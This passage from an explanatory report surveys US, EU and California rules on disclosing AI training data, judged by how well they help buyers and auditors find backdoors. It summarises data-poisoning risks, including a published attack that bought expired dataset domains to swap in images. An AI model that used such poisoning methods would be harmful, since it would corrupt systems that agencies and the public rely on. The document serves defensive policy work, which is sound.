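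OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds rules for language models, intended to keep ideological bias out of those that agencies buy. Vendors must describe how a model was built, trained and modified, unless it has a free open-source licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The minimum disclosure includes a use policy and model, system or data cards, according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies should avoid making vendors reveal the weights. This reasonably protects vendors, but trigger inversion, weight analysis and Microsoft's scanner all need the weights. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. The rules lapse in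 December 2027 unless OMB extends them, according to Digital Policy Alert.

#### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many federal agencies, put a more detailed clause into effect on 19 October 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, so it does not apply to an ordinary image classifier. Several of its terms are relevant to backdoors.

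- The contractor must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).
- FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports a seven-day limit for disclosing changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or degrade performance. The government may also run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time.
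- The contractor must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains, and must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors who design, develop or run the system.

Retraining that plants a backdoor might escape both kinds of notice, because the model keeps its name and its measured performance doesn't fall. The question about foreign governments is more relevant, but the answer depends on what the contractor can learn from its own suppliers.

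The clause also leaves the training data with the contractor. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the contractor keeps ownership of "Background Data", which includes information used to develop or improve the model. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom work, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Deletion protects the government's secrets, but it would also destroy the evidence if someone later suspected a backdoor. An agency that has fine-tuned a model for sensitive work should consider keeping a copy.

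Under the clause, contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to "fully open" models, which publish their weights, code and data. This exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights.

#### The European model clauses

European public bodies can use model clauses for buying AI, which a network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter one is for everything else. The clauses cover the supplier's handling of data, technical documentation, each side's rights to use the datasets, and audits on the buyer's behalf. They are voluntary, and price and liability belong in the main contract. They give a town council with no AI lawyer a convenient way to ask for data access before signing.

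### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must record where its training data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. The data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 comes closest to addressing backdoors, requiring the provider to take appropriate measures against attackers who manipulate the training set or a pre-trained component.

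The provider must also describe the data's origin, labelling and cleaning in technical documentation, and keep that documentation for ten years. This duty doesn't require anyone to keep the training set. The documentation's main readers are the national authorities that supervise the market, who can also demand full access to the training data. In some cases an independent assessor has the same access before the system goes on sale.

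Organisations that use a high-risk system, which the Act calls deployers, get much less. They receive instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, give information about the training data. A company that builds a component into a high-risk system is better placed, because it and the component's supplier must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking this rule, with lower caps for smaller firms. Free open-source components are exempt from the rule unless they are general-purpose models.

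Providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have separate duties. They must tell companies that build on their models what type of training data they used, where it came from and how they curated it. They must also publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template asks for the main datasets and, for text taken from the web, the top 10% of sites by volume, though small firms can list fewer. An attacker's 250 documents could easily be on a site that isn't listed. Providers of open-source models without "systemic risk" don't have to give builders this information but must still publish the summary.

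#### Systems already on the market

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties in the same amendment, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

The exemption covers a type and model, so one early sale also exempts identical units sold later. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells one face-recognition camera in November 2027 can keep selling identical cameras for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

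These rules favour the suppliers of old systems, whose data is the most likely to be missing. They could also discourage suppliers from repairing old classifiers, because an authority might consider fine-pruning a significant change to the design. A supplier who made the repair would then have to meet every requirement, which it could avoid by leaving the backdoor in place. It is uncertain whether authorities will read the rule this way.

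Many industrial classifiers were never classed as high-risk. The amendment excludes systems used only for quality control unrelated to safety, such as a typical classifier that separates sound parts from faulty ones. It also moves machinery to a separate law, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements for that law by August 2028.

Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't reconstruct what an old model was trained on, the Commission lets them publish a summary with gaps, as long as they identify and justify the gaps.

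### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their own websites. The amended act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, and developers must post the documentation before each new release. It must cover twelve kinds of information, which according to the law firm ECJ include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data, when the developer collected the data, and whether it cleaned them.

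The act covers some older systems that the European law exempts, and anyone can read the summary of training data it requires. But it applies only to AI that generates content such as text or images, so a plain classifier isn't covered. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists exemptions for systems that only operate aircraft, and for national security systems available only to federal bodies. The summary is also high-level. A reader would learn very little from "Photographs from public websites, cleaned to remove duplicates" about whether one of the websites belonged to an attacker.

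| Duty | Who receives the information | Use in finding a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk: documentation and access to data | Authorities, sometimes an independent assessor | Potentially high, if they examine the data itself |
| EU, high-risk: instructions for use | Organisations that use the system | Low |
| EU, high-risk: written agreement with component suppliers | The company building the system | Depends on the access agreed |
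| EU, general-purpose models: information for builders | Companies building on the model | May identify suspect sources |
| EU, general-purpose models: public summary | Anyone | May identify suspect sources |
| California, generative AI: website documentation | Anyone | May identify suspect sources |

### The argument over disclosure

Jacqui Irwin, who sponsored the California act, wanted people to be able to judge whether to trust a system, compare it with others and guard against its weaknesses, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Another argument for disclosure is that it helps careful suppliers compete. A supplier who pays for carefully vetted data can't charge more if buyers can't tell that data from a careless competitor's. And when many customers share one vendor's model, a public record lets any of them spot a bad source and alert the others.

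Suppliers' strongest objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California at the end of 2025, arguing that the act took its trade secrets. Pressure from industry also changed the GSA clause. A March 2026 draft would have required contractors to disclose their training methods, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). By June, the draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation requirements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The trade association BSA asked GSA to drop the requirement to disclose changes made to meet foreign rules, or to limit it to models altered specifically for a foreign government.

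Confidential inspection answers much of this objection. An authority or auditor can sample the "truck" pictures without passing them to a competitor, and would learn far more than the public does from a summary. But the right to inspect helps only if someone with the time and skill uses it, and an authority looking into discrimination or product safety may never think to look for tennis balls.

Privacy is a good reason not to publish photographs of identity cards, but a weaker reason to refuse an auditor access to them. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force (Osborne Clarke, 2026), so an auditor's inspection would need a lawful basis and proper safeguards. Banks and hospitals already arrange audits of sensitive records on these terms.

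A supplier's fear of copyright claims is harder to accommodate as a reason for not saying where the training data came from. Confidentiality might protect the supplier for a while, but a court could still order disclosure. For the buyer this is a poor excuse, because it leaves them with both the legal risk and the security risk.

Publishing the sources also creates a security risk. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that some large image collections were distributed as lists of web addresses, and that many of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the pictures. The researchers estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of one such collection. Attackers could use a detailed public list to find places to plant examples for the next model, so it is better to give the exact addresses only to auditors. Fingerprints of the original pictures would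 let anyone who downloads the collection detect a replacement.

### Official advice to organisations

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated "red team" (people who attack a system in order to test it) or a certification body examine an organisation's AI models before critical use. They also advise combining careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, runtime filtering, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring, because none of these safeguards is sufficient alone. They acknowledge that no single organisation can fully vet all the public data and pre-trained models it relies on, which is a good argument for shared certification. A body that tests models for many clients could also spread the cost of reference models among them.

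NIST gives its advice in several documents. In the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), it asks organisations to have policies for third-party software and data, to monitor pre-trained models along with the rest of the system, and to plan for the failure of high-risk third-party components. The owner of an old classifier, for example, may need a manual procedure ready in case a check signals a problem.

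SP 800-218A, a 2024 companion to NIST's secure software guidance, is more specific. It advises developers of generative models to analyse training data for signs of poisoning before using it, and to record the origin of each part, noting any whose origin is unknown. It is also meant for organisations that acquire AI systems, which can turn each practice into a question for the supplier. For example, "Which of your data has no known origin?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Is your data safe?" Like the Framework, this guidance is voluntary, so a private buyer has to write it into the contract to make it binding.

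### Who owes an answer in each setting

A company that outsources training may still have to document the training data, including anything the trainer added. Under the AI Act, this duty applies if the company has a high-risk system developed and sells it under its own name, because it then counts as the provider. If the contract doesn't cover this documentation, the company is responsible for facts it can't obtain, so it needs the trainer's records and a right of inspection from the start.

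For an old system, the original supplier may be gone, and the exemption for existing designs may mean that nobody has to document anything. That exemption ends in August 2030 for high-risk systems used by public authorities. If the training data for a benefits classifier has been lost, its provider can't describe where the pictures or records came from, and training a replacement on documented data may be the only practical way to comply.

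A person using a phone app has the weakest claim to information about a classifier. Someone who uses an app privately isn't a deployer under the AI Act, so providers don't legally owe them even the instructions for a high-risk system. Most app classifiers aren't high-risk. The Act's high-risk list leaves out systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. This exclusion probably covers much of the face recognition that unlocks accounts. The app's developer has contracts with the component supplier and the store, but the user isn't party to either.

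Some routes to information about training data are indirect. Anyone who has reason to think that a provider has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, which has the power to examine a high-risk system's data. If a bank refuses a loan because of a high-risk classifier's output, the applicant can ask the bank to explain the classifier's role. The bank must answer, but it probably hasn't seen the training data either.

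Users have more power to obtain evidence after an injury. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who presents a plausible claim for compensation can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include training records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.
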